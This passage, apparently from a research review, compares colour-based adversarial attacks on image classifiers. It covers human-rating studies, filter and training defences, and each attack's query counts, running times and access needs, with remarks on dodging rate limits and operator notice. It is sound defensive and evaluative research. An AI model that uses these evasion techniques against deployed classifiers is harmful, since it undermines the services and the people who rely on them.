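Fazlija and colleagues found almost no correlation between an altered image's human rating and the number of networks it fooled, even though larger colour changes tend to transfer better. They ran each image through four ordinary networks, a standard ResNet-50 and three transformers. The correlation was 0.060 for the hue shift, 0.076 for cAdv and −0.026 for NCF. They conclude that fooling people and fooling several networks are largely separate goals.

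That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. These correlations compare images from the same attack at one fixed setting, and they are also based on too few ratings. Most images also fooled none of the four networks (92.4% for the hue shift, 63.9% for cAdv and 60.7% for NCF). The results therefore don't contradict the trade-off that appears when an attacker increases an attack's strength, for example by changing cAdv's $k$.

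The standard ResNet-50 classified 98.9% of the original photographs correctly. On the recoloured images that fooled the robust network, its accuracy was 95.3% for the hue shift, 74.5% for cAdv and 65.6% for NCF. Many images that fooled the robust network therefore didn't fool an ordinary one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an attacker must use stronger colours against a robust network. This is partly because the attacks searched for the robust network's own weak points.

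Fazlija and colleagues ran a seventh study on an attack that Liu and colleagues designed in 2023 to transfer well. The attack doesn't rely on recolouring, and its images were made without access to the robust network. Only 108 of them fooled that network, a success rate of 3.6%. Their average rating was −0.518, against 0.487 for real images, so this attack also failed the equivalence test.

### Why the two human studies disagree

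Fazlija and colleagues ran cAdv with the settings that Bhattad and colleagues recommend, $k=4$ and 50 hints. Workers in Bhattad's study chose such images over untouched ones 47.3% of the time. The equivalent rate in Fazlija's study can be estimated at only about 4% (own calculation from the averages and standard deviations of the ratings, assuming the ratings are normally distributed).

Forced choices and ratings measure different things, but that difference alone can't explain the gap, because the 4% estimate already comes from converting ratings into choices. Someone who finds both pictures slightly odd must still pick one in a forced choice, but can mark both as doubtful on a rating scale.

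The differences in test conditions matter more. Bhattad and colleagues' workers saw each pair of images for three seconds, and the two images often showed unrelated subjects. The only reported check on the workers' effort was to exclude anyone who finished in under 30 seconds. Fazlija and colleagues' participants had studied examples of edited pictures and passed three sets of checks. They could take as long as they liked over each image, and spent about six seconds on average.

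Guessing would have pushed the earlier scores towards 0.5. If every attentive worker recognised the noisiest BIM images as fake, their score of 0.332 would mean that two thirds of all answers were guesses. Removing the same share of guesses from cAdv's results would lower its score from 0.473 to about 0.42 (own arithmetic). That is still far above 4%, so guessing alone does not explain the difference either.

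The images in the two studies probably differed. Bhattad and colleagues attacked a standard ResNet-50, which cAdv fooled almost every time. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a robust network, using photographs that were especially easy for it to classify, and cAdv succeeded on under a third of them. They noticed stronger colours in their images than in the attacks' original papers, and suggest that either fooling the robust network required larger changes or the earlier researchers had picked flattering examples. Fazlija and colleagues had an easier task in one respect, because they accepted any wrong label, while Bhattad and colleagues aimed for a particular one.

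The researchers' interests may also have contributed to the disagreement. Bhattad and colleagues were testing their own attack, so they had an interest in natural-looking results. Fazlija and colleagues had no attack to promote, but their testing framework looks more valuable if earlier claims are wrong. Fazlija and colleagues' screening and statistics are much stronger, and their result deserves more weight for the conditions they tested. Repeating their study with cAdv images made for a standard ResNet-50 would show how much of the disagreement comes from the robust network.

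SCOOTER's results don't cover ColorFool, ReColorAdv or AdvCF. For ColorFool, the main human evidence is still the sharing comparison in which it came last. Both studies tested whether the colours looked real, but participants weren't asked what object they saw, so the studies didn't test the assumption that people would still give each recoloured picture its original label.

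## How the attacks fare against defences

A defender can filter images before classification or train the classifier to withstand attacks. Most of these defences were designed to stop the fine noise of norm-bounded attacks, and they are much less effective against recolouring.

### What filters remove

The simplest filter reduces colour depth by rounding each channel to fewer levels. Four bits per channel give 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the 0–255 scale. If noise raises a value from 136 to 142, rounding returns it to 136. If an attack recolours the same pixel to 176, rounding gives 170, so most of the change survives. Rounding can also magnify noise, turning a change from 144 to 146 into one from 136 to 153.

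A median filter replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, such as a 3×3 square. Scattered nudges up and down mostly drop out. A recolouring moves all the neighbours together, so the median moves with them. For AdvCF this is exact. Its curves never reverse the order of two values, so for the nine values $x_1, \dots, x_9$ in one channel of a 3×3 square,

$$\text{median}\big(F_\theta(x_1), \dots, F_\theta(x_9)\big) = F_\theta\big(\text{median}(x_1, \dots, x_9)\big).$$

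Filtering the recoloured picture gives the same result as recolouring the filtered original, so the filter undoes none of the attack (own derivation).

JPEG compression represents each 8×8 block of pixels as a mixture of patterns, from flat to finely striped, and stores the fine patterns less precisely. This barely alters the block's average colour, which is what a recolouring changes. Most encoders also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, which removes fine colour detail but not a broad tint.

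### Filters as detectors

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues also used these filters to detect attacks. They ran the classifier on an image and on a filtered copy, then added up the differences between the two sets of class probabilities. A large total suggests that the label depends on fine detail the filter removed. For each filter setting, they chose a threshold that 5% of clean training images exceeded.

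On the Places365 scenes, with ResNet-50 as the classifier and untargeted attacks, this method detected 95% of BIM's images but only 25% of ColorFool's and 27% of the hue shift's. JPEG was generally the most effective filter for detection.

Even the 25% may overstate how well the detector works. There were 14 filter settings, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. If an image counts as detected when any setting flags it, the method would also flag more than 5% of clean photographs. The rate would be 51% if the settings' errors were independent (own arithmetic), but it is probably much lower because the errors overlap.

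Filters didn't reliably restore the original labels of recoloured images. Even after the most effective filter for each case, the hue shift and both versions of ColorFool still succeeded on more than 60% of images across all the datasets and classifiers tested. Filtering recovered the original label about 70% of the time for DeepFool and SparseFool, which make very small or very sparse changes.

In these tests, the attacker doesn't know about the filter. An attacker who can query the complete system can run the random search on the classifier and filter together and keep only images that fool both.

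### cAdv after filtering

Bhattad and colleagues tested targeted attacks, so their figures aren't directly comparable with ColorFool's. They made the images to fool ResNet-50 and then filtered them. Before filtering, each attack in the table succeeded against ResNet-50 at least 99.8% of the time.

| Attack | JPEG, quality 75 | 4-bit colour | 5-bit colour | 2×2 median | 3×3 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
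| BIM | 12.73% | 28.62% | 86.66% | 34.28% | 21.56% |
| C&W | 11.50% | 12.00% | 30.50% | 22.00% | 14.50% |
| cAdv, $k=1$ | 52.33% | 47.78% | 76.17% | 36.28% | 50.50% |
| cAdv, $k=4$ | 42.61% | 38.39% | 69.67% | 34.34% | 40.78% |
| cAdv, $k=8$ | 38.22% | 36.62% | 67.06% | 31.67% | 37.67% |

The paper calls these misclassification rates, but they probably count only images that still receive the target label. In the same comparison, an unfiltered ResNet-152 has a rate of 1.08% on BIM's images, which would be implausibly low if all wrong labels were counted.

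cAdv survives JPEG more than three times as often as BIM. With 5-bit colour, however, BIM does better than cAdv, and with the 2×2 median filter they are about equal. The 5-bit result makes sense because the levels are only about 8 steps apart, while BIM's largest changes average 13 steps. Many of them therefore survive the rounding. At 4 bits the levels are further apart than BIM's changes, and its success drops sharply.

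Bhattad and colleagues attribute cAdv's resistance to JPEG compression to its large, smooth changes. But at $k=4$, JPEG still stops 57% of the attacks that had worked (own calculation), even though a broad tint should survive compression at quality 75 almost unchanged. Either many of these images were only just over the boundary to the target label, or cAdv also relies on fine colour variations. Its hints and mask give it enough freedom to produce such variations, and JPEG would remove them by reducing colour resolution.

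### Discarding colour

Converting every image to greyscale before classification is an obvious defence against recolouring. Yuan and colleagues tried this on VGG-19, using images that each attack had made to fool Inception-v3. The table shows the share of the 1,000 photographs that VGG-19 misclassified. The last two columns, calculated for this report, subtract its errors on untouched photographs given the same treatment.

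| Images | No defence | JPEG | Greyscale | Added errors, no defence | Added errors, greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 11.4% | 17.4% | 26.7% | – | – |
| NCF | 57.7% | 62.6% | 37.9% | 46.3 | 11.2 |
| Hue shift | 45.8% | 52.7% | 33.6% | 34.4 | 6.9 |
| ColorFool | 31.8% | 42.1% | 31.1% | 20.4 | 4.4 |
| AdvCF (ACE) | 24.1% | 31.2% | 30.8% | 12.7 | 4.1 |
| cAdv | 23.4% | 30.6% | 27.8% | 12.0 | 1.1 |
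| ReColorAdv | 19.9% | 26.9% | 34.4% | 8.5 | 7.7 |

Greyscale conversion removes most of the perturbation added by five of the six attacks. It doesn't restore accuracy, mainly because VGG-19 was trained on colour photographs and makes more than twice as many mistakes without colour. For cAdv, AdvCF and ReColorAdv, the conversion reduces accuracy more than the attack does.

The remaining errors depend largely on how each attack changes lightness. cAdv holds lightness fixed and adds only 1.1 points to the error rate. ColorFool changes it only through clipping and adds 4.4 points, while the hue shift and NCF let it vary more and add more errors than ColorFool. ReColorAdv's effect on VGG-19 seems to come mostly from lightness, since removing colour hardly reduces it. Differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

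A network trained on greyscale pictures from the start should make fewer mistakes on them than VGG-19 does. It would also be immune to any recolouring that leaves the greyscale copy unchanged, because its input would be identical. However, it would confuse things that differ mainly in colour, such as limes and lemons, and attacks on lightness would still work.

Yuan and colleagues found that some filters made NCF more successful. Its success rate on VGG-19 rose from 57.7% to 62.6% with JPEG, 66.2% with NRP (a network trained to remove adversarial noise) and 73.5% with ComDefend (a compression network). They attribute this to the filters damaging features the classifier needs. In a picture of a great egret, for example, JPEG and NRP blurred the feathers, and ComDefend added repeating patterns.

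Most of this increase comes from the filters themselves, which raise VGG-19's error even on untouched photographs, to between 16.8% and 28.2%. NCF adds about as much error with a filter (45 to 49 percentage points) as without one (46 points). ColorFool, by contrast, adds 38 points with ComDefend, up from 20 without it (own arithmetic).

### Training against small changes

Adversarial training shows the classifier attacked images during training, so that it learns to label them correctly. The usual form solves

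$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} J\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the classifier's weights. The inner step looks for the most damaging change within the budget, and the outer step adjusts the weights to cope with it. Nothing in the formula refers to changes larger than $\epsilon$, so there is no particular reason to expect protection against recolouring.

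Hosseini and Poovendran attacked a CIFAR-10 network that was among the most robust of its time to norm-bounded attacks. The hue shift cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 8.4%, according to their results table (their introduction gives 8.6%). The attack succeeded on about 90% of the images the network had classified correctly, compared with 94% for the undefended VGG16 (own arithmetic).

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues defended a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 by combining training on BIM images with Prototype Conformity Loss, a training objective that keeps the network's internal representations of different classes apart. With the defences, ColorFool's success rate rose from 99.4% to 99.9%, and the hue shift's rose from 86.7% to 96.6%. The combined defence was fairly weak even against BIM, its intended target, which still succeeded half the time.

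The low success rate of cAdv against a robust ResNet-152 is weak evidence that robust training helps. Bhattad and colleagues had made the targeted images for ResNet-50, and such images rarely keep their target label on another network. At $k=4$, 12.5% of them succeeded against the robust ResNet-152 and 14.13% against an ordinary one. At $k=2$ and $k=8$, the attack succeeded more often against the robust network than the ordinary one. The sample may also be small, as several of the percentages for the robust network are multiples of 1/72.

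Yuan and colleagues' transfer tests support this reading. One of their robust networks is a ResNeXt trained on attacked images, with layers that remove noise from its internal features. It misclassified 19.8% of untouched photographs. NCF raised this error rate by 40 percentage points, the hue shift by 30 and cAdv by 13. The same images raised an ordinary ResNet-50's error rate by 40, 29 and 13 points (own arithmetic). The two networks differ in design, but the similar increases provide no evidence that this defence helps against recolouring. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the noise-removing layers have little to remove from a recoloured image.

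### A robust network that resisted

In SCOOTER, by contrast, the hue shift fooled a robust ImageNet ResNet-50 on only 14.2% of images, and cAdv fooled it on 30.8%. Several differences from the CIFAR-10 tests could explain these lower rates.

The dataset and its resolution are unlikely to be the main reason. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the hue shift succeeded about as often on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. ImageNet's 1,000 classes should also make an untargeted attack easier, because there are more wrong labels.

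The most important factor for the hue shift is probably that Fazlija and colleagues used photographs that the network classified with high confidence. Hsiung and colleagues attacked a similar network, also a norm-robust ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, without selecting photographs by confidence. Changing only the hue lowered its accuracy from 62.4% to 38.1%, a success rate of 39% on correctly classified images (own arithmetic). Their attack was the weaker one, since its gradient search had done much worse than random draws against ordinary networks, yet it succeeded nearly three times as often as Fazlija and colleagues' attack.

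Stronger training doesn't explain the hue shift's failure well. In Hsiung and colleagues' tests, the same attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 33% of the images that network had classified correctly, slightly less often than it fooled the norm-robust network.

Robust training probably did help against cAdv. The attack almost always succeeds against an ordinary ResNet-50, even when it must produce one particular wrong label, and a confident initial classification wouldn't normally be enough to stop a gradient attack with so many adjustable values. JPEG compression makes cAdv less effective, which suggests that the attack relies partly on fine colour variations. If so, training against small pixel changes would weaken it. NCF adjusts only 12 numbers and makes much larger changes, and it still fooled the robust network on 92.2% of images.

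Attacking an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same photographs would show whether the robust training or the selection of photographs lowered the success rates. If the hue shift still succeeded on only about 14%, the selection would be responsible. If cAdv returned to nearly 100%, the robust training would explain its drop.

### Training on recoloured images

The more direct defence is to train on the kind of change the attacker makes. Hosseini and Poovendran trained VGG16 on the original images and recoloured copies in every pass through the training data, with hue shifts from the whole colour wheel and saturation shifts between −1 and 1. Its accuracy under the hue-shift attack rose from 5.7% to 69.1%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 93.6% to 89.9%.

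Training on randomly shifted images works well because the attack has only two parameters, so random examples can cover most of what the attacker might try. Some weakness remains, since the attacker can choose the worst of up to 1,000 shifts for each image. Hosseini and Poovendran caution that the network hasn't necessarily learned to recognise objects at a higher level, and is probably still vulnerable to other changes that preserve meaning. An attack such as ColorFool, which recolours regions separately, would test whether it is.

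Hsiung and colleagues trained against several kinds of change at once. Their attack applies them one after another,

$$x' = A_n\big(\cdots A_2(A_1(x;\, \delta_1);\, \delta_2) \cdots;\, \delta_n\big),$$

where each $A_i$ is an operation such as a hue shift and $\delta_i$ is its strength, which the attack adjusts by gradient steps. The order matters. If the attack brightens a pale pink until it clips to white, for example, a later increase in saturation can't bring the pink back. Choosing the order by optimisation instead of at random raised the attack's success rate by an average of 7 points on ImageNet and 9 on CIFAR-10.

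The defence, generalised adversarial training (GAT), trains the classifier on the resulting images. Training from scratch was unstable, so GAT starts from a network already robust to norm-bounded attacks. The table shows the accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. From the third column on, each column adds to the combination of attacks in the column before it.

| Training | Clean | Hue | + saturation | + rotation and brightness | + contrast | + pixel noise |
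|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 45.8% | 25.8% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Norm-robust | 62.4% | 38.1% | 33.9% | 14.4% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| GAT | 60.0% | 51.0% | 48.2% | 42.2% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

GAT is much more accurate than the norm-robust network under every combination of attacks, and only 2.4 points less accurate on clean images. Compared with the ordinary network, it is only 2.4 points more accurate against hue and saturation together and 16 points less accurate on clean images, so a defender worried only about these two attacks would gain almost nothing.

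GAT's advantage grows when the attacker can also rotate the image and change its brightness. None of the published combinations includes hue, saturation and brightness together without rotation, so it's unclear how much of this gain comes from colour and brightness rather than rotation.

GAT loses accuracy on clean images mostly because it starts from a norm-robust model. Training an ordinary network on colour changes alone might reduce that loss, as it did for Hosseini and Poovendran, though they used a much easier dataset.

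The colour attacks in this test were also mild, and a random search might find shifts that still fool GAT. NCF's colour matrices, ColorFool's region-by-region recolouring and cAdv's local colour changes all go beyond the changes used to train GAT.

Hsiung and colleagues argue that norm-bounded tests give an incomplete picture of robustness. They ranked ten leading norm-robust CIFAR-10 networks by a standard norm-bounded test and by their own attack. The rank correlation between the two was 0.36 when the attack applied its operations in random order and 0.38 when the order was optimised, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the rankings from the two versions of the attack had a correlation of only 0.16, so the ten networks may be too similar for either test to rank them reliably.

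### Newer and stronger models

A better classifier can offer some protection without any added defence. In Agarla and Cavallaro's test, ColorFool fooled the recent ConvNeXt-L far less often than it did older networks.

Yuan and colleagues' results for two defences also suggest that the underlying network matters. One defence randomly resizes and pads the image, and the other removes noise with a learned filter. Both ran on their developers' own models, which misclassified at most 2.4% of unaltered photographs. NCF's images fooled them 26.0% and 23.5% of the time, less than half its success rate against VGG-19 with JPEG compression. These tests don't separate the defence's effect from the model's.

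Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, could serve as detectors. GPT-4o flagged about nine in ten recoloured images in SCOOTER, with few false alarms, and did far better than the filters. Its task was easier because the colours in these images were unusually strong and its instructions described common kinds of editing.

GPT-4o only rated how edited each picture looked, so the test doesn't show whether recolouring would make it misname the object. Asking it to name the object in each original and recoloured copy would measure that directly.

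## What each attack costs to run

How practical an attack is to run depends partly on who hosts the network it calls. Each call runs the network on one image. A thousand calls take seconds or minutes on the attacker's own computer, but on someone else's online service they may cost money, hit a rate limit or alert the operator, who would see the same photograph arrive in hundreds of different colours.

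### Access to the classifier

*Back in Black* sorts most black-box attacks by the information they use. Score-based attacks need the classifier's probabilities, decision-based attacks need only its label, and transfer attacks rely on a substitute model. The survey lists ColorFool separately as "non-traditional" because it ignores norms. But both ColorFool and the hue shift are decision-based in that they need only the label, so they work on almost any system the attacker can query often enough.

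Hosseini and Poovendran allow up to 1,000 queries per image. *Back in Black* reports that SurFree, a decision-based attack that looks for small changes, can succeed with 500 or fewer.

cAdv, ReColorAdv and AdvCF need gradients, which a closed service doesn't provide. NCF needs them too, but takes them from a substitute on the attacker's computer, so it sends no queries to the real target while making the image. An attacker can use the other three in the same way, at the price of a lower success rate.

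An attacker can avoid training a substitute model only if a suitable one already exists. Anyone can download one for ImageNet's classes, but the attacker may have to train one for a service with its own set of labels. The original method for this queries the target to label the training pictures. Labelling 10,000 pictures would take 10,000 queries, as many as the hue-shift attack makes on ten photographs if it reaches its limit of 1,000 on each (own arithmetic).

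### One-off training

cAdv needs a colourisation network, and ColorFool and NCF each need a segmentation network. Training these networks is a one-off cost, separate from the cost of running them on each image.

When Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues called the colourisation approach expensive, they were referring to the one-off training of the network. They mention the per-image fine-tuning separately. But ColorFool's segmentation network also had to be trained, on photographs whose objects people had outlined by hand, whereas a colourisation network can learn from any colour photograph. Zhao and colleagues criticise both attacks for relying on networks that need massive data for pre-training.

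Attackers can download the networks instead of training them, as long as the pictures they attack resemble the training photographs. A segmentation network trained on streets and rooms, for example, would be little use on microscope slides. The hue shift, ReColorAdv and AdvCF don't have this problem because they need no extra network.

### Calls per image

Random search uses only forward passes, in which the classifier labels an image. A gradient step needs a forward pass and a backward pass, and takes roughly as long as two or three forward passes. We calculated the counts below ourselves from the published algorithms.

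The hue shift takes between 1 and 1,000 forward passes. ColorFool takes one segmentation pass and then one forward pass per trial, for up to $N$ trials. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues don't state the value of $N$ they used, and Zhao and colleagues set it to 500.

In ColorFool, $N$ also affects the number of classifier calls in successful searches, because the largest possible colour shift on trial $n$ is $128n/N$. Suppose the classifier changes a photograph's label only when a wall shifts by at least 20 units in one channel. With $N = 1{,}000$, the first 156 trials are too weak to succeed, but with $N = 500$, only the first 78 are. A lower $N$ therefore saves calls on easy images as well as hard ones, but it leaves fewer draws at each strength and makes the maximum shift grow in larger steps. Weak early trials are less of a problem for the hue shift, which uses the full range of hues from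 the first trial.

cAdv runs the colourisation network once to choose its hints. Every step after that goes forwards and backwards through both the colourisation network and the classifier. Bhattad and colleagues stop once the target label is stable but give no maximum number of steps, so the attack has no published upper limit on calls.

AdvCF runs for a fixed number of steps and then returns an image that fools the classifier if it found one, so easy and hard photographs take the same amount of computation. Zhao and colleagues used 100 steps in their main comparison. They also ran ReColorAdv for 100 steps, a third of the number that Laidlaw and Feizi used on CIFAR-10.

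NCF also has a fixed cost. It needs one segmentation pass, followed by these calls to the substitute:

- 500 forward passes to compare colour draws (50 draws × 10 restarts)
- 150 gradient steps (15 steps × 10 restarts)
- 10 forward passes to choose the best of the ten results.

That makes 660 calls, or the equivalent of about 810 to 960 forward passes. AdvCF's 100 steps are equivalent to 200 to 300.

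Much of NCF's computation improves its success rate only modestly. When Yuan and colleagues tested parts of the attack separately, 50 draws plus a single gradient search fooled unseen networks slightly more often than the best of 500 draws, and used less than a fifth of the computation. The full attack raised the success rate by another 6.5 percentage points but needed about ten times as many calls as the single search.

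An attacker who needs any photograph to get through, not a particular one, could do without the substitute. A single random NCF draw takes no classifier calls. On photographs that the unseen networks had originally labelled correctly, it would succeed about 17% of the time, or once in every six submissions, compared with about once in every 2.5 for the full attack (own arithmetic, assuming that recolouring never corrects a mistake). If it is easy to keep submitting photographs and nobody is watching for failed attempts, the full attack's 660 calls may not be worth making.

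### Easy and hard images

The cost of a random search varies enormously between images. If a share $p$ of the possible recolourings fools the classifier, and the search stops after $N$ trials, the expected number of trials is

$$E = \frac{1 - (1-p)^N}{p}.$$

If each trial succeeds with probability $p = 0.5$ on an easy photograph and $p = 0.002$ on a hard one, a search limited to 1,000 trials takes an average of 2 trials on the easy photograph and about 432 on the hard one, where it still fails 13.5% of the time. These figures are this report's own arithmetic.

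Suppose an attacker has nine easy photographs and one hard one. The mean is 45 trials per photograph, but most of the easy ones need only one or two, while the hard one averages 432, or 96% of the total. Averaging only the successful searches would be more misleading, because it would leave out the longest searches and lower the hard photograph's average from 432 to 344.

The formula assumes that $p$ stays constant, but $p$ changes during the search because both attacks allow larger changes on later trials. Real results still show the same skew. When Hosseini and Poovendran attacked VGG16, the search used all 1,000 trials on 5.7% of images and still failed. Because of those failures, the mean would have been about 58 trials even if every other image had needed only one. The median and the share of images that reach the limit would be more informative than the mean.

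### Measured times

Zhao and colleagues timed four of the colour attacks against Inception-V3 on 299×299-pixel images, using a single NVIDIA Tesla P100 graphics card with 12 GB of memory. AdvCF took 12 seconds per image, cAdv and ReColorAdv 15 seconds each, and ColorFool 40 seconds. BIM, the norm-bounded attack, took 10 seconds with the same number of gradient steps as AdvCF, so using colour curves takes only slightly longer than attacking pixels directly. cAdv, which also runs a colourisation network at every step, is only 50% slower than BIM.

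The cAdv figure is probably lower than it would be with the original settings. Zhao and colleagues raised the attack's learning rate to 0.001, ten times Bhattad and colleagues' rate, so that it would converge within 100 steps. At the original rate, the hints and mask would need roughly ten times as many steps to change as much, which would take about 150 seconds per image (own estimate). Bhattad and colleagues' attacks were also targeted, which is harder.

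ColorFool's 40 seconds is an average over images that took very different amounts of time. The attack failed on 39.8% of them, and each failure used all 500 trials. If successful searches took 100 trials on average, a success would have taken about 15 seconds and a failure about 77 (my estimate, which ignores segmentation time). ColorFool may therefore be as fast as the gradient attacks on easy photographs.

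These times also assume that images are processed one at a time. When Zhao and colleagues ran AdvCF on 25 images at once, the time fell from 12 seconds to about one second per image. At that rate, 1,000 photographs would take about 17 minutes instead of 3 hours and 20 minutes (own arithmetic). In the one-at-a-time test, using 8 pieces per curve instead of 64 cut the time by 25% but lowered the success rate by 15%.

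Random search should be even easier to speed up, because no trial depends on the result of the one before. An attacker with a local copy of the classifier could test 25 recolourings of one photograph together and keep the earliest success, wasting at most 24 calls. Gradient steps on a single image have to run one after another. ColorFool's gap could narrow or close if every attack ran in batches.

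ColorFool also takes more computation on larger images, because it recolours the photograph at full resolution on every trial. A 12-megapixel photograph has about 134 times as many pixels as the test images (own arithmetic). The attacker could instead search on a small copy, apply the successful shifts to the original and check the label again. This also works for AdvCF's curves and NCF's matrix, which can be applied to an image of any size.

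The other two attacks, the hue shift and NCF, have no comparable timings. Zhao and colleagues didn't time either, and Hosseini and Poovendran give no running time. Yuan and colleagues name their hardware, an NVIDIA TITAN Xp with 12 GB of memory, but not the seconds per image. If each of NCF's 660 calls took as long as one BIM step on the P100, the total would be 66 seconds, plus segmentation and colour conversion (own estimate). The true time is probably lower, since most of those calls are only forward passes and the attacker could run the draws in batches.

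Attacks that use diffusion models need more computation per step. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SCA*, claim an average speed 12 times that of the state-of-the-art attacks, partly because their method needs only 10 to 20 denoising steps where earlier ones often needed around 1,000. But each step of their attack repeats the whole denoising process, so it runs the image generator 10 to 20 times, whereas a step of cAdv runs the colourisation network once.

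### The costs side by side

The call counts are own arithmetic, and all times are for one image on a Tesla P100 with 12 GB of memory.

| Attack | Access to the target | Extra networks | Calls per image | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | Predicted label | None | 1 to 1,000 forward passes | No comparable figure |
| ColorFool | Predicted label | Segmentation | 1 segmentation pass, then 1 to $N$ forward passes ($N = 500$ when timed) | 40 s |
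| AdvCF | Gradients | None | 100 gradient steps | 12 s, or about 1 s in batches of 25 |
| ReColorAdv | Gradients | None | 100 gradient steps when timed, 300 in the original CIFAR-10 tests | 15 s |
| cAdv | Gradients | Colourisation | 1 colourisation pass, then gradient steps through both networks (100 when timed, no published maximum) | 15 s |
| NCF | None while making the image | Segmentation and a substitute classifier | 1 segmentation pass, then 510 forward passes and 150 gradient steps on the substitute | No comparable figure |
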